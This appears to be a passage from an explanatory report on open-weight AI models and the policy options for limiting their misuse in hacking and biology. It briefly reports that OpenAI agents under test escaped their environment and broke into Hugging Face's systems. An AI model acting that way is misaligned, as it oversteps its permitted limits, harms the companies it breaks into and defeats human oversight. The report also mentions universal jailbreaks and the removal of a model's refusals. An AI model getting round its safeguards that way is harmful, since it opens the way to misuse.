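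Limits on distillation would slow followers that learn from a closed model's answers. Developers can check who their customers are and ban suspicious accounts, but a follower can then turn to another company's model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did when Anthropic tightened its safeguards. All the leading companies would therefore have to impose similar limits, and stricter access drives away customers. In June 2026 the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the shutdown raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals.

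Security against theft keeps a lead from ending early in a leak, as the NSA's did with EternalBlue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies. These policies are the companies' own commitments and include measures to protect information. Even perfect security would only keep the lead from being cut short, since a follower can train its own model without the leader's weights.

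A developer could instead publish a model that never learned the dangerous material, for example by removing hazardous documents from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this approach, "capability limitation", among the possible protections. A user can undo a trained refusal, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to find the documents and train the model on them, or give it the information while it works. Leaving out the material should help most where the danger lies in specialised facts, as in parts of virology.

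Filtering training data is less promising for hacking, which depends on general programming skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding flaws, and the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not aimed for that improvement. Deleting hacking manuals from the training data would not have prevented it. Leaving out the practice might have, but it would also have made the model worse at finding flaws for defenders, which is one reason people want the model.

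Sytsma expects controlling the models to become less useful in the long run. He recommends using the time gained to control the other things an attacker needs, since those may stay scarce. In biology, this could mean restricting DNA orders and laboratory equipment. There is less to restrict in hacking, because an attacker with a model needs little more than computers and an internet connection.

### What the law allows

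Governments could also require safety tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, or forbid publication if the model exceeds some level of ability. In late 2026, American, European and Chinese rules still left developers largely free to publish.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed frontier models for cybersecurity risk but doesn't cover open ones. The framework therefore leaves out the models that a developer can't withdraw after release.

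The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half as many, so it was probably below the threshold. The European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

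Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. The Next Web, citing Graham Webster of Stanford, reports that China's rules mainly address political content and social stability, with less focus on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

### Should governments restrict release?

The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release. If a government wrongly delays a harmless model, the developer can publish it later, but if a dangerous model is released, people will keep copies of it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its cybersecurity test. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

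Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, though the companies can at least repair those safeguards.

A restriction by one country may have little effect. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would have left the lag on general tests at 93 days. A Chinese ban would have lengthened it to 177 days. If the same lags applied to hacking, the earlier calculation implies that the Chinese ban would have reduced the share of systems still vulnerable from about 60% to 35%. The United States could therefore benefit a lot from a restriction that only China could impose. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that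 governments should concentrate on securing government and private systems.

Supporters of open weights add that restrictions would deprive defenders of useful tools. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

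The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, at least to a company with many AI specialists. It is weak evidence that one would help hospitals, which may not have the staff to use it. But programmes like Glasswing also exclude most defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had announced access for about 200 organisations. Everyone else had to rely on weaker or more restricted models while the selected partners prepared.
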